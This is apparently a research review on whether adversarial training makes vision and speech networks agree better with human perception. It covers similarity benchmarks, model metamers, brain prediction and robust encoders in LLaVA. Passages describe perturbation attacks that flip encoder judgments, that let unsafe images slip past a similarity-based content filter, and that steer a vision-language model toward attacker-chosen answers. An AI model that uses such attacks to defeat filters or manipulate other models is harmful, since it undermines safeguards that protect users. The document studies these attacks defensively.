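Researchers have already collected several hundred thousand human judgments of which of two images is more like a third. This question has only two possible answers, whereas asking people what an inverted picture shows invites many. An encoder's embeddings also yield a choice for each set of three images, so the encoder's agreement with people can be stated as a percentage.

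### From embeddings to a choice

In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test, let $x$ be the reference image and $x_0$ and $x_1$ the two candidates. To get a prediction from an encoder $f$, one embeds all three images and takes the candidate whose embedding has the larger cosine with that of the reference:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{i\in\{0,1\}}\;\cos\big(f(x),\,f(x_i)\big)$$

If the cosines are 0.82 for the first candidate and 0.74 for the second, the encoder predicts the first, which counts as correct if people also chose it. The encoder's score is the share of triplets it predicts correctly, and guessing would give 50%. Only the order of the cosines matters, so 0.82 and 0.81 would give the same prediction.

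An attacker can exploit this by making a faint change to the reference image. The change might move the cosines to 0.77 and 0.79, which reverses the prediction even though a person sees the same three pictures. In this test, robust accuracy is the share of triplets for which the prediction stays correct under such an attack.

Cosine similarity is a simplified model of how people judge similarity. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites evidence from the 1970s that people's judgments are asymmetric and depend on context, whereas the cosine between two embeddings is symmetric and unaffected by context. The forced-choice task partly avoids this problem by fixing which image is the reference.

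### Two collections of human choices

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, introduced BAPPS, a dataset of human judgments of distorted image patches. Each reference patch is 64 by 64 pixels and comes with two distorted versions. Some distortions are traditional, such as noise, blur, shifts and compression. Others come from neural networks, or from real programs that enlarge images, sharpen video, add colour or fill in missing video frames. The patches are small so that people judge low-level appearance and pay little attention to what the picture shows.

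People often disagree about these patches. Five people judged each test triplet, and Zhang and colleagues scored a measure by the fraction of them who agreed with its choice, so a measure scored 0.8 if it picked the candidate that four of the five preferred. A person who picks that candidate with probability 0.8 would score $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$ on average, so a good measure can outscore an individual. People averaged 73.9%, three networks trained to classify photographs scored between 67% and 69%, and pixel-by-pixel distance scored 63.2%. This work produced the LPIPS measure, which compares two images by the activations they produce in several layers of an image-classification network, with weights fitted to the human choices.

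The other dataset, NIGHTS, covers what Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) call mid-level similarity in *DreamSim*. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make each triplet of images from a single prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by a category name. The images in a triplet therefore usually show the same kind of thing, but differ in pose, viewpoint, colour, shape or the number of objects. The team showed 100,000 triplets to people over ten rounds, dropping a triplet as soon as anyone disagreed. The 20,019 that remained had at least six unanimous votes each.

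This filtering makes the answers in NIGHTS much more consistent than those in BAPPS, so a perfect measure could score close to 100%. It also limits the dataset to comparisons that people find obvious. As a check, Fu and colleagues flashed pairs of images for half a second each and asked people whether the two images were identical. Measures that predicted the forced choices well also tended to predict which images people would mistake for each other.

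### What robust training changes

Croce and colleagues ran both tests on ordinary encoders and their robust versions. The robust versions were trained with either FARE, which preserves the original embeddings, or TeCoA, which relies on class labels. None of the encoders below was trained on human similarity choices. The attacks changed only the reference image, by up to 4/255 per colour value, the same limit as in training.

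| Encoder | Training | NIGHTS | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Ordinary | 85.1% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 0.0% |
| | FARE | 91.1% | 71.8% | 74.1% | 20.3% |
| | TeCoA | 91.0% | 79.1% | 74.1% | 29.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Ordinary | 85.1% | 0.0% | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| | FARE | 90.6% | 71.5% | 74.1% | 19.3% |
| | TeCoA | 91.9% | 79.4% | 74.0% | 27.8% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B | Ordinary | 87.2% | 0.0% | 68.2% | 0.0% |
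| | FARE | 90.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| | TeCoA | 92.3% | 81.9% | 74.1% | 26.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Ordinary | 81.7% | 0.0% | 65.6% | 0.1% |
| | FARE | 87.2% | 65.4% | 73.2% | 14.2% |
| | TeCoA | 89.1% | 74.9% | 74.0% | 21.5% |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | Ordinary | 90.2% | 1.1% | 71.5% | 0.1% |
| | FARE | 90.9% | 72.2% | 74.4% | 23.7% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Ordinary | 85.7% | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.1% |
| | FARE | 88.4% | 70.3% | 73.5% | 18.4% |

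Every robust version agrees with people more often than the encoder it came from, even on unaltered images. This is unusual, because adversarial training normally lowers accuracy on such images somewhat. The CLIP models gain 3.4 to 7.4 points on NIGHTS and 5.0 to 8.4 on BAPPS. The NIGHTS test set holds about 2,000 triplets, so a six-point gain means about 120 more answers that match human judgments, far more than chance would explain.

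The robust encoders also withstand $\ell_2$ attacks of size 3, which were not used in their training. Their accuracy on NIGHTS under these attacks is between 52% and 80%, while no ordinary encoder exceeds 1.3%. On BAPPS, every robust encoder falls below 30% under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, which is worse than guessing because the attack is designed to produce wrong answers. Many BAPPS candidates are probably almost equally far from the reference, so a small shift would be enough to reverse their order.

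The gain does not seem to come mainly from the extra training on ImageNet photographs, even though just over half of the NIGHTS categories come from ImageNet. Fine-tuning starts from a copy of the original encoder, so the FARE loss on unaltered images is already zero, and only the perturbed images can change the weights. The gain also appears on NIGHTS categories from outside ImageNet. With FARE, ViT-B/32 rose from 84.3% to 89.4% on those and from 85.7% to 92.3% on the ImageNet categories. The larger gain on the ImageNet categories suggests that the choice of training images still matters somewhat.

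DINO and DINOv2, which have no text encoder, both improved, so the effect does not require language supervision. DINO's gain on NIGHTS is weak evidence by itself, because a rise from 90.2% to 90.9% is only about 14 triplets. DINOv2's gain of 2.7 points and the two encoders' gains of 2.9 and 6.3 points on BAPPS are stronger evidence.

The gain on BAPPS varies widely by kind of distortion. For ViT-B/32 with FARE, agreement rose from 61.1% to 70.8% on artificially coloured patches and from 58.6% to 65.0% on deblurred video, but stayed at 78.2% on traditional distortions. Robust training also narrowed the differences between encoders. Ordinary encoders score from 65.6% to 71.5% on BAPPS, while robust ones score from 73.2% to 74.4%, whatever their architecture and original training.

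No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison, so these figures all come from one group's training runs, though they cover six encoders and two datasets.

### DreamSim, R-LPIPS and LipSim

Other researchers have built similarity measures by training on human choices directly. DreamSim, by Fu and colleagues, joins the embeddings of DINO and two CLIP models into one long vector. Without further training this combination scores 90.8% on NIGHTS, less than the single ConvNeXt encoder with TeCoA. Fu and colleagues then fine-tuned it on NIGHTS with the loss

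$$L=\max\big(0,\;m-(d_{\text{other}}-d_{\text{chosen}})\big),\qquad d=1-\cos$$

which is zero once the candidate that people chose is closer to the reference than the other one by a margin $m$ of 0.05. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights fixed and learns small corrections to them, amounting here to about 0.67% of the parameters. The score rose to 96.2%.

However, DreamSim is easy to attack. R-LPIPS and LipSim, both from the same team, are two different attempts to make learned measures robust. *R-LPIPS* (Ghazanfari, Garg et al., 2023) fits the LPIPS weights to BAPPS by adversarial training, attacking one of the candidate images at each step. This improved agreement with human choices under attack but not on unattacked images, where agreement averaged over the six kinds of distortion was 69.8% for LPIPS and 69.2% for R-LPIPS. This is the closest to a contrary result,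 although LPIPS had already learned from the same human choices, which may have left little room for robustness to improve it.

Croce and colleagues report 72.8% for R-LPIPS on BAPPS, so the two teams probably scored the dataset differently. The human consistency of 73.9%, measured on the original scale, is therefore not a safe benchmark for the figures of about 74% in the table above.

LipSim comes with a mathematical guarantee. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, used a network built so that its output never moves further than its input, a property called 1-Lipschitz:

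$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le\|\delta\|_2$$

All its embeddings have length one, so the cosine is a simple product of vectors. Let $M$ be the gap between the two cosines, $M(x)=f(x)\cdot\big(f(x_0)-f(x_1)\big)$. When an attacker adds $\delta$ to the reference, the gap changes by at most

$$\big|M(x+\delta)-M(x)\big|\le\|\delta\|_2\,\|f(x_0)-f(x_1)\|_2$$

The prediction therefore cannot flip if $\|\delta\|_2$ is smaller than $M(x)/\|f(x_0)-f(x_1)\|_2$. The earlier cosines of 0.82 and 0.74 give a gap of 0.08. If the embeddings of the two candidates are 0.4 apart, no change smaller than 0.2 can reverse the choice.

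LipSim's network first learned to imitate DreamSim's embeddings on ImageNet and then trained on NIGHTS. A larger margin in the second step gave stronger guarantees but lower accuracy on unaltered triplets. With a margin of 0.5, LipSim was correct on 82.9% of unaltered triplets. It was provably correct on 66.4% against changes of size 0.14 and on 23.5% against changes of size 0.42. With a margin of 0.2, these figures were 85.6%, 62.9% and 11.2%.

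Croce and colleagues tested all these measures under the same attacks:

| Measure | Human choices used in training | NIGHTS | $\ell_\infty$ attack (4/255) | $\ell_2$ attack (size 3) | BAPPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | NIGHTS | 96.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 73.1% |
| R-LPIPS | BAPPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 26.9% | 72.8% |
| LipSim, first step only | NIGHTS, through DreamSim | 86.6% | 8.6% | 26.5% | 74.2% |
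| LipSim, margin 0.5 | NIGHTS | 85.1% | 32.8% | 53.1% | 73.1% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B, TeCoA | None | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.5% | 74.1% |
| CLIP ConvNeXt-B, FARE, tuned with LoRA | NIGHTS | 95.3% | 85.6% | 81.6% | 74.9% |

The robust CLIP encoder beats R-LPIPS and LipSim on NIGHTS by a wide margin, with and without attacks, although it was not trained on human similarity judgments. Its robust accuracy is not guaranteed, but a stronger attack seems unlikely to lower it much. When Croce and colleagues ran the $\ell_2$ attack on the FARE version for 1,000 steps instead of 100, accuracy fell only from 66.1% to 65.6%, and a gradient-free attack caused no further errors.

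LipSim is a smaller network of a different design, so its lower score on NIGHTS may have little to do with robustness. After its first step, LipSim scores 74.2% on BAPPS, slightly more than the DreamSim model it learned to imitate and about the same as robust CLIP. A second way of making a model robust therefore gives similar agreement with human judgments of low-level appearance.

Robust similarity measures matter most when someone has a reason to fool them. Croce and colleagues built a simple filter for pornographic images, which gives each new image the label of its nearest neighbour in a labelled collection. With ordinary CLIP, the filter caught 91.6% of unsafe images, but it caught only 4.2% after an attack of size 8/255 meant to make them look safe to the filter. With the robust FARE version of CLIP, it caught 92.2% without the attack and 75.0% with it.

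### Where the advantage shrinks or disappears

Fine-tuning on NIGHTS nearly removes the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and robust encoders. After LoRA tuning, the ordinary ConvNeXt encoder scores 95.4% and its FARE version 95.3%. The corresponding scores are 94.8% and 95.3% for ViT-B/32, and 94.5% and 95.0% for DINO. The robust encoders keep their resistance to attack and stay about 2 to 4 points ahead on BAPPS.

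Ordinary encoders must therefore already compute most of what they need to predict these choices, and small corrections are enough to make that information usable. Training a small network on top of the frozen encoder works less well, reaching 90.2% with ordinary ConvNeXt and 94.5% with the TeCoA version, so the corrections seem to be needed inside the encoder as well as at its output.

An encoder's high score after tuning is weak evidence that it was human-like beforehand. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) shows this with THINGS, another set of human judgments. The similarity patterns of different vision models typically correlated with one another at only 0.2 to 0.5 before fitting, but became much more alike after each model was fitted to the human choices with a linear transformation.

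The benefit of robust training disappears on THINGS. The dataset contains 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people about images of 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). Participants saw three objects and picked the odd one out. An encoder's prediction is the image left over after finding the most similar pair, and guessing gives 33% accuracy. Croce and colleagues measured 50.7% for ordinary ConvNeXt CLIP, 51.2% for the FARE version and 48.1% for the TeCoA version. DreamSim, which was trained on NIGHTS, scored 47.5%.

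The three objects in a THINGS question usually belong to different categories, so people have to compare what the objects are. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) argues that the task leads people to judge by meaning more than appearance, which favours models such as CLIP. Fu and colleagues had already found that tuning on NIGHTS raises agreement with human judgements on BAPPS but lowers it on THINGS.

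Newer work also suggests that there is more than one kind of human similarity for an encoder to match. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), DINOv2 matched people best on colour similarity but was only average at picking the odd one out by meaning, while CLIP was best at meaning and unremarkable on colour. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) uses two further datasets, ImageNet-HSJ and CIFAR-10H, that would suit a test of robust encoders. On THINGS and ImageNet-HSJ, distances in most of the paper's trained encoders had correlations of 0.39 to 0.70 with human distances, compared with 0.11 for an untrained network.

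Robust encoders are worse than the original encoders at other tasks that people do well. On ImageNet, the accuracy of ConvNeXt CLIP fell from 71.8% to 62.6% with FARE and 67.1% with TeCoA. Its average accuracy on 13 other classification datasets fell from 71.6% to 60.2% with FARE and 56.2% with TeCoA. The robust versions were also worse at finding other photographs of the same Paris landmark, where a standard retrieval score dropped from 74.6 to 64.1 with FARE and 58.8 with TeCoA. An encoder that better matches human judgments of similarity also won't necessarily label images as people do, since Reznik and colleagues found that robust classifiers and people still disagree about contested images.

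### Why robust training might help

Croce and colleagues extend the usual account of robust classifiers. They hypothesize that adversarial training suppresses fragile patterns that mean nothing to people, leaving features that are more likely to reflect "higher order semantic concepts". As support, they cite the readable gradients of robust classifiers and earlier evidence that robust networks, like people, rely more on shape than on texture.

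*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders were much less sensitive than the original to random noise added to images. If part of the distance between two image embeddings comes from patterns that people can't see, removing that part should bring the distance closer to the difference people perceive.

The explanation based on semantic concepts fits the results less well. Every robust encoder improves on BAPPS, which depends least on meaning, but there is no clear gain on THINGS, which depends most on it, and classification gets worse. It seems more likely that robust training increases the share of the total distance that comes from visible differences. The jump on artificially coloured patches also suggests this, as does Fu and colleagues' finding that DreamSim is more sensitive to colour than DINO and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.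 They also removed colour, shading or background from NIGHTS triplets to see which of DreamSim's choices changed. Repeating this test with ordinary and robust versions of one encoder would show which visible properties the robust version relies on more.

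## Speech and sound recognition networks

A digital recording is a list of numbers giving the air pressure at each instant, and an attacker can shift those numbers slightly, as with the pixel values of an image. Adversarial training therefore works on sound with the same min-max formula. Researchers can use speech networks to test whether robust training brings models closer to human perception in general or only to human vision.

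Most of the evidence comes from Josh McDermott's laboratory at MIT and its collaborators. It concerns whether models share human invariances, which is the sense of human alignment that metamers test.

### From sound wave to cochleagram

The laboratory's speech networks begin with a fixed model of the ear, which *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) describes. A two-second clip, sampled 20,000 times a second, contains 40,000 numbers. The model passes the clip through 211 filters, each covering a band of frequencies between 50 and 10,000 Hz. The bands are spaced to match the human ear, which separates low frequencies more finely than high ones. For each band, the model tracks the strength of the sound over time, keeps 200 values per second and raises each value to the power 0.3. This last step imitates the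 ear's compression of loudness, so a tenfold increase in strength only about doubles the value.

A convolutional network processes the resulting cochleagram, a grid of 211 frequency bands by 390 moments in time, much like an image. The laboratory used two such networks. CochCNN9 has nine stages, and CochResNet50 uses a deeper design from image recognition. Both learned to identify the word in the middle of a clip, out of 793 possible words, from training clips with added background noise. Every step from the waveform to the word is differentiable, so an attacker can follow the gradient back to the sound.

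### Making a model metamer

A model metamer is a synthetic input that produces nearly the same activations at one stage of a network as a natural input. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers of spoken words by starting from faint random noise $x'$ and adjusting it to reduce its mismatch with a natural clip $x$:

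$$\frac{\|A_k(x)-A_k(x')\|}{\|A_k(x)\|}$$

Here $A_k$ stands for all the activations at stage $k$. The network's weights stay fixed while 24,000 steps of gradient descent change the sound. The method needs an input that can change by tiny amounts, so metamers are harder to define for text.

Matching one stage also fixes all the later ones, because each stage computes its activations from those of the stage before:

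$$A_{k+1}(x)=g_{k+1}\big(A_k(x)\big)$$

If two sounds produce the same activations at stage $k$, they also produce the same activations at every later stage and the same final word. Their activations at earlier stages can still differ. The set of metamers for a clip therefore stays the same or grows from one stage to the next. CochResNet50 has shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers, so the team matched activations only at points where all the paths rejoin.

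Gradient descent never produces a perfect match, so the team kept a metamer only if it met two conditions. Its activations had to match those of the original far better, on three measures of similarity, than the activations of randomly paired training clips match each other. The network also had to assign the metamer and the original the same word.

People then listened to the metamers and reported the word they heard. If the network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise words, listeners should still hear the original word. A metamer may sound strange, but this does not count against the network, which learned only to recognise words. Failing the test can rule a model out, but passing it is weak evidence by itself. A network that copied its input unchanged would produce perfectly recognisable metamers without being able to recognise speech.

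The procedure uses no augmentations or penalties, and neither do the plain inversions of CLIP by Croce and colleagues. When Feather and colleagues tried a smoothness penalty on an ordinary image network, its metamers became easier to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than those of an adversarially trained network without the penalty.

### What listeners heard

The team used 400 clips from a collection of spoken *Wall Street Journal* text, each with a different target word. Listeners took part online after a test confirmed they were wearing headphones. They typed one of 793 allowed words, so guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time. Each experiment had 20 listeners, who heard every clip once, either in its natural form or as a metamer from one stage of one network. In earlier laboratory sessions with the same task, people identified 86% of natural clips, and the online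 listeners did about as well.

Metamers from early stages generally resembled the original clip, and people could recognise them. Those from the late stages of both networks sounded like noise, and human recognition fell steeply towards chance, even though each network still assigned them the correct word. The networks had therefore learned to ignore differences that matter greatly to human listeners.

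Feather and colleagues suggest that the brain may preserve information about both the word and the speaker while keeping the two separate. Training a network only to name words does little to make it preserve anything else about the sound. They also suggest that each person may have private invariances, which nobody can test because making a metamer requires access to the system's internal responses. However, several changes to the training or design of networks made metamers easier to recognise, so a system can recognise words without having invariances this strange.

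### Adversarial training at two points

An adversarial change can be made to the waveform these networks receive or to the cochleagram that the ear model produces from it. Feather and colleagues trained separate networks against each kind, and both kinds of training made the networks more robust. To test whether any benefit came simply from training on slightly altered clips, they also trained networks on random changes of the same size. Random changes seldom point in a direction that harms a network, so training on them gives little protection from attack.

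The table reports the size of the differences in human recognition as partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1. This is the share of the variation in scores that the choice of training explains, after excluding variation from other known sources. Here it measures how consistently the training mattered across listeners, not how many more words they recognised.

| Where the adversarial changes were made | Difference from ordinary training | Difference from random changes |
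|---|---|---|
| Waveform | Above 0.33 for four networks, 0.015 for a fifth | Above 0.20 |
| Cochleagram | Above 0.84 | Above 0.88 |

Training on adversarial changes to the waveform made metamers more recognisable in four of five networks. The exception was a CochResNet50 trained against $\ell_2$ changes of size 1, whose metamers were no easier to recognise than those of the ordinary network. Training on adversarial changes to the cochleagram helped in every case, and it helped more than waveform training in both network designs. Random changes to the waveform or cochleagram did not bring the same benefit.

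Even so, many metamers from the late stages of adversarially trained networks remained unrecognisable, and in every network they were harder to recognise than natural speech. Adversarial training narrowed the gap between networks and listeners, as it did for image networks in the same paper.

The advantage of the cochleagram may come from the threat model. A limit on changes to the waveform doesn't match what people notice well, because it treats a faint hiss during a silence the same as that hiss under a loud vowel. Dapello and colleagues acknowledge that waveform changes large enough to alter a network's answer are often audible. A limit on changes to the cochleagram applies after filtering and compression similar to the ear's, so it may come closer to what people can hear. Feather and colleagues did not test this explanation.

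### Robustness and recognisability come apart

Adversarial training made the networks more robust and their metamers more recognisable. To check whether the robustness caused the improvement in recognisability, Feather and colleagues compared the two across 17 auditory networks. The correlation was 0.63, but it came mainly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among the adversarially trained networks alone, there was no obvious relationship.

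This auditory evidence is weak on its own. Only nine of the 17 networks had adversarial training, too few to detect a moderate correlation reliably. The team also measured robustness only against changes to the waveform, although the networks with the most recognisable metamers had been trained against changes to the cochleagram.

The paper's image experiments strengthen the case. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and the recognisability of the networks' metamers was 0.31, which was not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier. One smooths its signals before downsampling them, and the other begins with filters and noise modelled on the primate visual cortex. The two were about equally robust, but people recognised the smoothing network's metamers much more often.

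The smoothing prevents aliasing, in which rapid fluctuations appear as slow ones because a system keeps too few samples of a signal. An earlier paper from the laboratory, *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019), found that reducing aliasing makes auditory metamers easier to recognise, although those from the deepest layers stayed unrecognisable. Metamers can therefore become more recognisable without adversarial training.

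Robustness and recognisable metamers are also logically separate. Let $H(x)$ be the sounds that people cannot tell apart from a clip $x$, and $M(x)$ the sounds to which the network gives the same word as $x$. Let $N_k(x)$ be the metamers of $x$ at stage $k$, and $W(x)$ the sounds in which people hear the same word as in $x$. Then

$$\text{robustness: } H(x)\subseteq M(x),\qquad \text{recognisable metamers: } N_k(x)\subseteq W(x)$$

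A robust network gives the right word for every clip that sounds just like the original, but it can still assign the same word to some kinds of hiss.

This weakens the claim that robustness itself brings a network closer to human perception. The random-change control is good evidence that adversarial training itself has an effect, but the amount of robustness a network gains poorly predicts the size of that effect. Aggarwal and colleagues found the same for readable gradients in image classifiers.

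It is still unclear why adversarial training helps. Neuroscience News quotes Feather as saying "we don't really know why it has that effect". The min-max formula constrains a network only near natural clips, while a metamer begins as noise and may end up far from any of them.

Feather and colleagues tested whether each network's metamers were recognisable to other networks. Across 144 stages of the auditory networks, the metamers that other networks recognised were largely the ones that people recognised. Adversarial training made a network's metamers easier for other networks to recognise, whichever point the training targeted. The researchers conclude that much of the mismatch between networks and people comes from invariances specific to individual networks, and that adversarial training removes some of them.

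Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested a related idea on images by making each metamer match several networks in turn. If private invariances are the problem, matching several networks should cancel many of them. Late-stage metamers became recognisable when the set consisted of convolutional networks, robust or not, but not when it consisted of ordinary transformers. The study assessed recognisability with other networks and image-quality measures, so the result supports the private-invariance account but does not show what people would recognise.

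### Robustness from internal noise

Dapello and colleagues made a speech network robust without training it on adversarial examples. Their StochCochResNet50 adds new random noise to the cochleagram each time it processes a clip. This loosely imitates neurons, whose responses to the same stimulus vary from one presentation to the next. They tried several noise levels, and the network was most robust when the average cochleagram value was about 1.1 times the standard deviation of the noise.

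At that level, the network was only slightly less accurate under $\ell_\infty$ attacks than one trained adversarially against such attacks. Under $\ell_2$ attacks, the adversarially trained network was the most robust of those tested, but it took about 114 hours to train, compared with 18 for the noisy network. Noise can make a defence look better than it is by hiding the gradient from the attacker, so the team averaged the gradient over eight noisy runs at each attack step. The noisy network kept part of its advantage when they switched the noise off for testing, so training with noise had changed what it learned.

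The noise protects the network by turning each clip into a cloud of possible cochleagrams. A small attack leaves the clip inside its own cloud, where the network has already learned to give the right word. Dapello and colleagues checked this by training a linear classifier to separate attacked cochleagrams from clean ones, and found that they became harder to separate as the attack got smaller. Too much noise makes the clouds of different words overlap and lowers accuracy on ordinary speech, which explains the peak.

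The adversarially trained network has no noise of its own to mask an attack. Its responses became insensitive to small changes only at a late layer, whereas the noisy network's were stable from the cochleagram onwards, relative to the variation that its own noise caused. When the team tested the noisy network without noise, its responses to small attacks looked more like those of the adversarially trained network. Two networks can therefore be about equally robust and still process attacked sounds differently.

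Dapello and colleagues infer from the noisy network's robustness that its representation is more human-like, but the later metamer results make that inference doubtful. A listening test with this network's metamers would show whether robustness gained from noise also makes them recognisable. The random-change control of Feather and colleagues does not answer this question, because its changes were much smaller. If the two papers scale the cochleagram alike, the noise in StochCochResNet50 has a total $\ell_2$ size of about 36, compared with 1 for the random changes. The nearest evidence is discouraging. The AlexNet with noise modelled on the visual cortex was robust, but its metamers were much less recognisable than those of the smoothing AlexNet.

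### Predicting activity in the auditory cortex

Feather and colleagues also compared their networks with functional MRI scans of eight people listening to 165 natural sounds. They predicted the response at each small location in the auditory cortex from a weighted sum of a network's activations. Across the 17 networks, prediction accuracy was unrelated to how recognisable the metamers were, with a correlation of −0.06. Adversarial training seemed to affect how well listeners recognised the metamers, but it made little difference to predictions of brain activity.

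Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, traced this to the choice of sounds. They compared an ordinary speech network with a version trained against changes to the cochleagram, and found that the two made almost identical predictions for natural sounds. No brain recording could favour one over the other if their predictions were the same. The team therefore synthesised sounds on which the predictions would differ, by minimising

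$$\sum_i\left(\operatorname{cov}\big(E_i^{S},E_i^{R}\big)^2+\frac12\sum_{m\in\{S,R\}}\big[\operatorname{var}(E_i^{m})-V_i\big]^2\right)$$

where $E_i^S$ and $E_i^R$ are the responses that the standard and robust networks predict at brain location $i$. The covariance term makes the two sets of predictions unrelated across sounds. The variance term makes both networks predict large differences between sounds, with a target $V_i$ of five times the variance for natural sounds, so that real responses would stand out from the scanner's noise. Some of the resulting sounds resembled speech, while others were wavering tones or dense clouds of noise.

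Six new people heard these sounds in the scanner. The robust network predicted their brain responses slightly better than it did for natural sounds, while the standard network's accuracy dropped to nearly zero. A fuller report by the same team, *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* (2026), found that the robust network did better than the standard one in every auditory region tested.

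This is strong evidence that adversarial training brings a speech network's responses closer to human listeners' responses, though it comes from one research team. The synthesis uses the gradients of both networks, so it probably exploits the standard network's sensitivity to patterns that people barely notice. That makes the comparison a severe test of the standard network, but the method optimised the sounds against both networks in the same way, and the robust one still predicted the responses. The result also means that the near-zero correlation in the earlier study is weak evidence against a link between metamers and brain responses, because natural sounds barely distinguished the networks.

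Brain recordings also show an invariance that ordinary speech networks lack. Liao, Boebinger and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural networks, trained on invariant recognition tasks, struggle to predict hierarchical invariance*, recorded from electrodes in 13 neurosurgical patients who heard speech with and without filtering, echoes, background noise or a whisper-like voice. These distortions affected responses less with distance from the primary auditory cortex. CochCNN9, CochResNet50 and HuBERT, a transformer trained on unlabelled speech, predicted the responses over time better than a simpler acoustic model, but none of them reproduced this increase in invariance. Repeating the test with adversarially trained versions would show whether robust training helps with distortions that occur in ordinary listening.

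### Gradients, similarity judgments and distorted sound

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether people can recognise a word in the input gradient of a speech network. The gradient could be displayed as a cochleagram, but few people can read one. It could also be played as sound, but a faint or unusual sound might be hard to recognise even if it contained the right features. Metamers provide indirect evidence about gradients because they are produced by thousands of gradient steps. People recognise the metamers of robust networks more easily, which suggests that these networks' gradients contain more of the information listeners need.

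Work on similarity judgments has used knowledge of human hearing to try to make models more robust. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) builds this knowledge into a measure of how alike two pieces of music sound, and uses it to defend against attacks. The measure scored 81.2% at telling noticeable changes from imperceptible ones when checked against human forced-choice judgments, on a scale that combines missed changes with false alarms. The opposite test would compare how well a sound encoder agrees with people before and after adversarial training, as Croce and colleagues did for images.

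Researchers have also applied adversarial training beyond speech. In *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, Alfonso Sallo and Esmaeilpour (2020) used it on six sound-classification networks. Attacks then needed larger changes to succeed, but the networks became somewhat less accurate on unaltered inputs. These performance measures do not show whether the networks came to process sound more as people do.

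Some studies compare networks with listeners on ordinary distortions. In *From sound to source* (2026), distortions that made everyday sounds harder for people also tended to make them harder for networks (correlations between 0.59 and 0.89), but people were more robust than every network. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (2026) found that Arabic speech recognisers came close to human accuracy in moderate noise but fell behind in harsher conditions. Adversarial training might not close this gap, even where it makes a network's metamers easier for people to recognise. In the image networks of Feather and colleagues, accuracy on distorted or unusual pictures did not correlate significantly with how well people recognised the metamers.

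## Robust vision encoders inside models that answer in words

Most people who use an image encoder do so through a vision-language model, which answers written questions about a photograph, so they never see the encoder's gradients or distances. If adversarial training brings the encoder's features closer to the ones people use, the model might describe photographs more as a person would. But the language model that writes the answers might not use what changed in the features.

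### From pixels to an answer

Most of this research uses LLaVA, an open model with three parts. An image encoder, normally CLIP's, turns a photograph into a set of vectors. A small network called the projection maps these vectors into the space in which a language model represents its tokens (words or pieces of words). The language model, Vicuna, then receives the image vectors and the question as one sequence and writes the answer token by token. Training minimises

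$$L(\theta;x,p,y)=-\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(y_t\mid y_{<t},\,x,\,p\big)$$

where $x$ is the image, $p$ the question and $y_t$ the $t$-th token of the correct answer. The projection learns first, from captioned images. Then the projection and the language model learn together to follow instructions about images. The encoder usually stays fixed throughout.

Every part of the model is differentiable, so an attacker can follow the gradient from the answer back to the pixels. An untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct answer, while a targeted attack lowers the loss on a sentence the attacker chose.

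A robust encoder may help even without an attack. *SHIELD* (2025) names the encoder's sensitivity to minor perturbations as one of three causes of object hallucination, in which a model describes things that are not in the image. However, the gains on similarity judgments came from comparing two whole embeddings by their cosine, which LLaVA never computes. LLaVA's projection can amplify some directions and suppress others, so it may already extract the relevant information from an ordinary encoder. Similarly, Croce and colleagues found that small learned corrections brought ordinary encoders level with robust ones on the NIGHTS judgments.

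### Swapping the encoder

The approach that requires the least computation is to put a robust encoder into a finished model without retraining the rest. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) designed FARE for this purpose in *Robust CLIP*; it preserves the original embeddings. TeCoA may not preserve them, because its loss depends only on the angles between embeddings, so training can change their lengths without penalty. This matters for LLaVA, which uses the embeddings without normalizing them. Fine-tuning the encoder took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

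The table below gives their results for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters. The caption score, CIDEr, measures how well a caption's phrases match those in human-written captions of the same photograph, with more weight on rarer phrases, and can exceed 100. The question-answering column gives accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. Attacks changed each colour value by up to 4/255.

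| Encoder (training limit) | Captions | Captions, attacked | Questions | Questions, attacked | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% | 84.5 |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% | 80.8 |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% | 76.3 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 21.8% | 75.9 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% | 72.2 |

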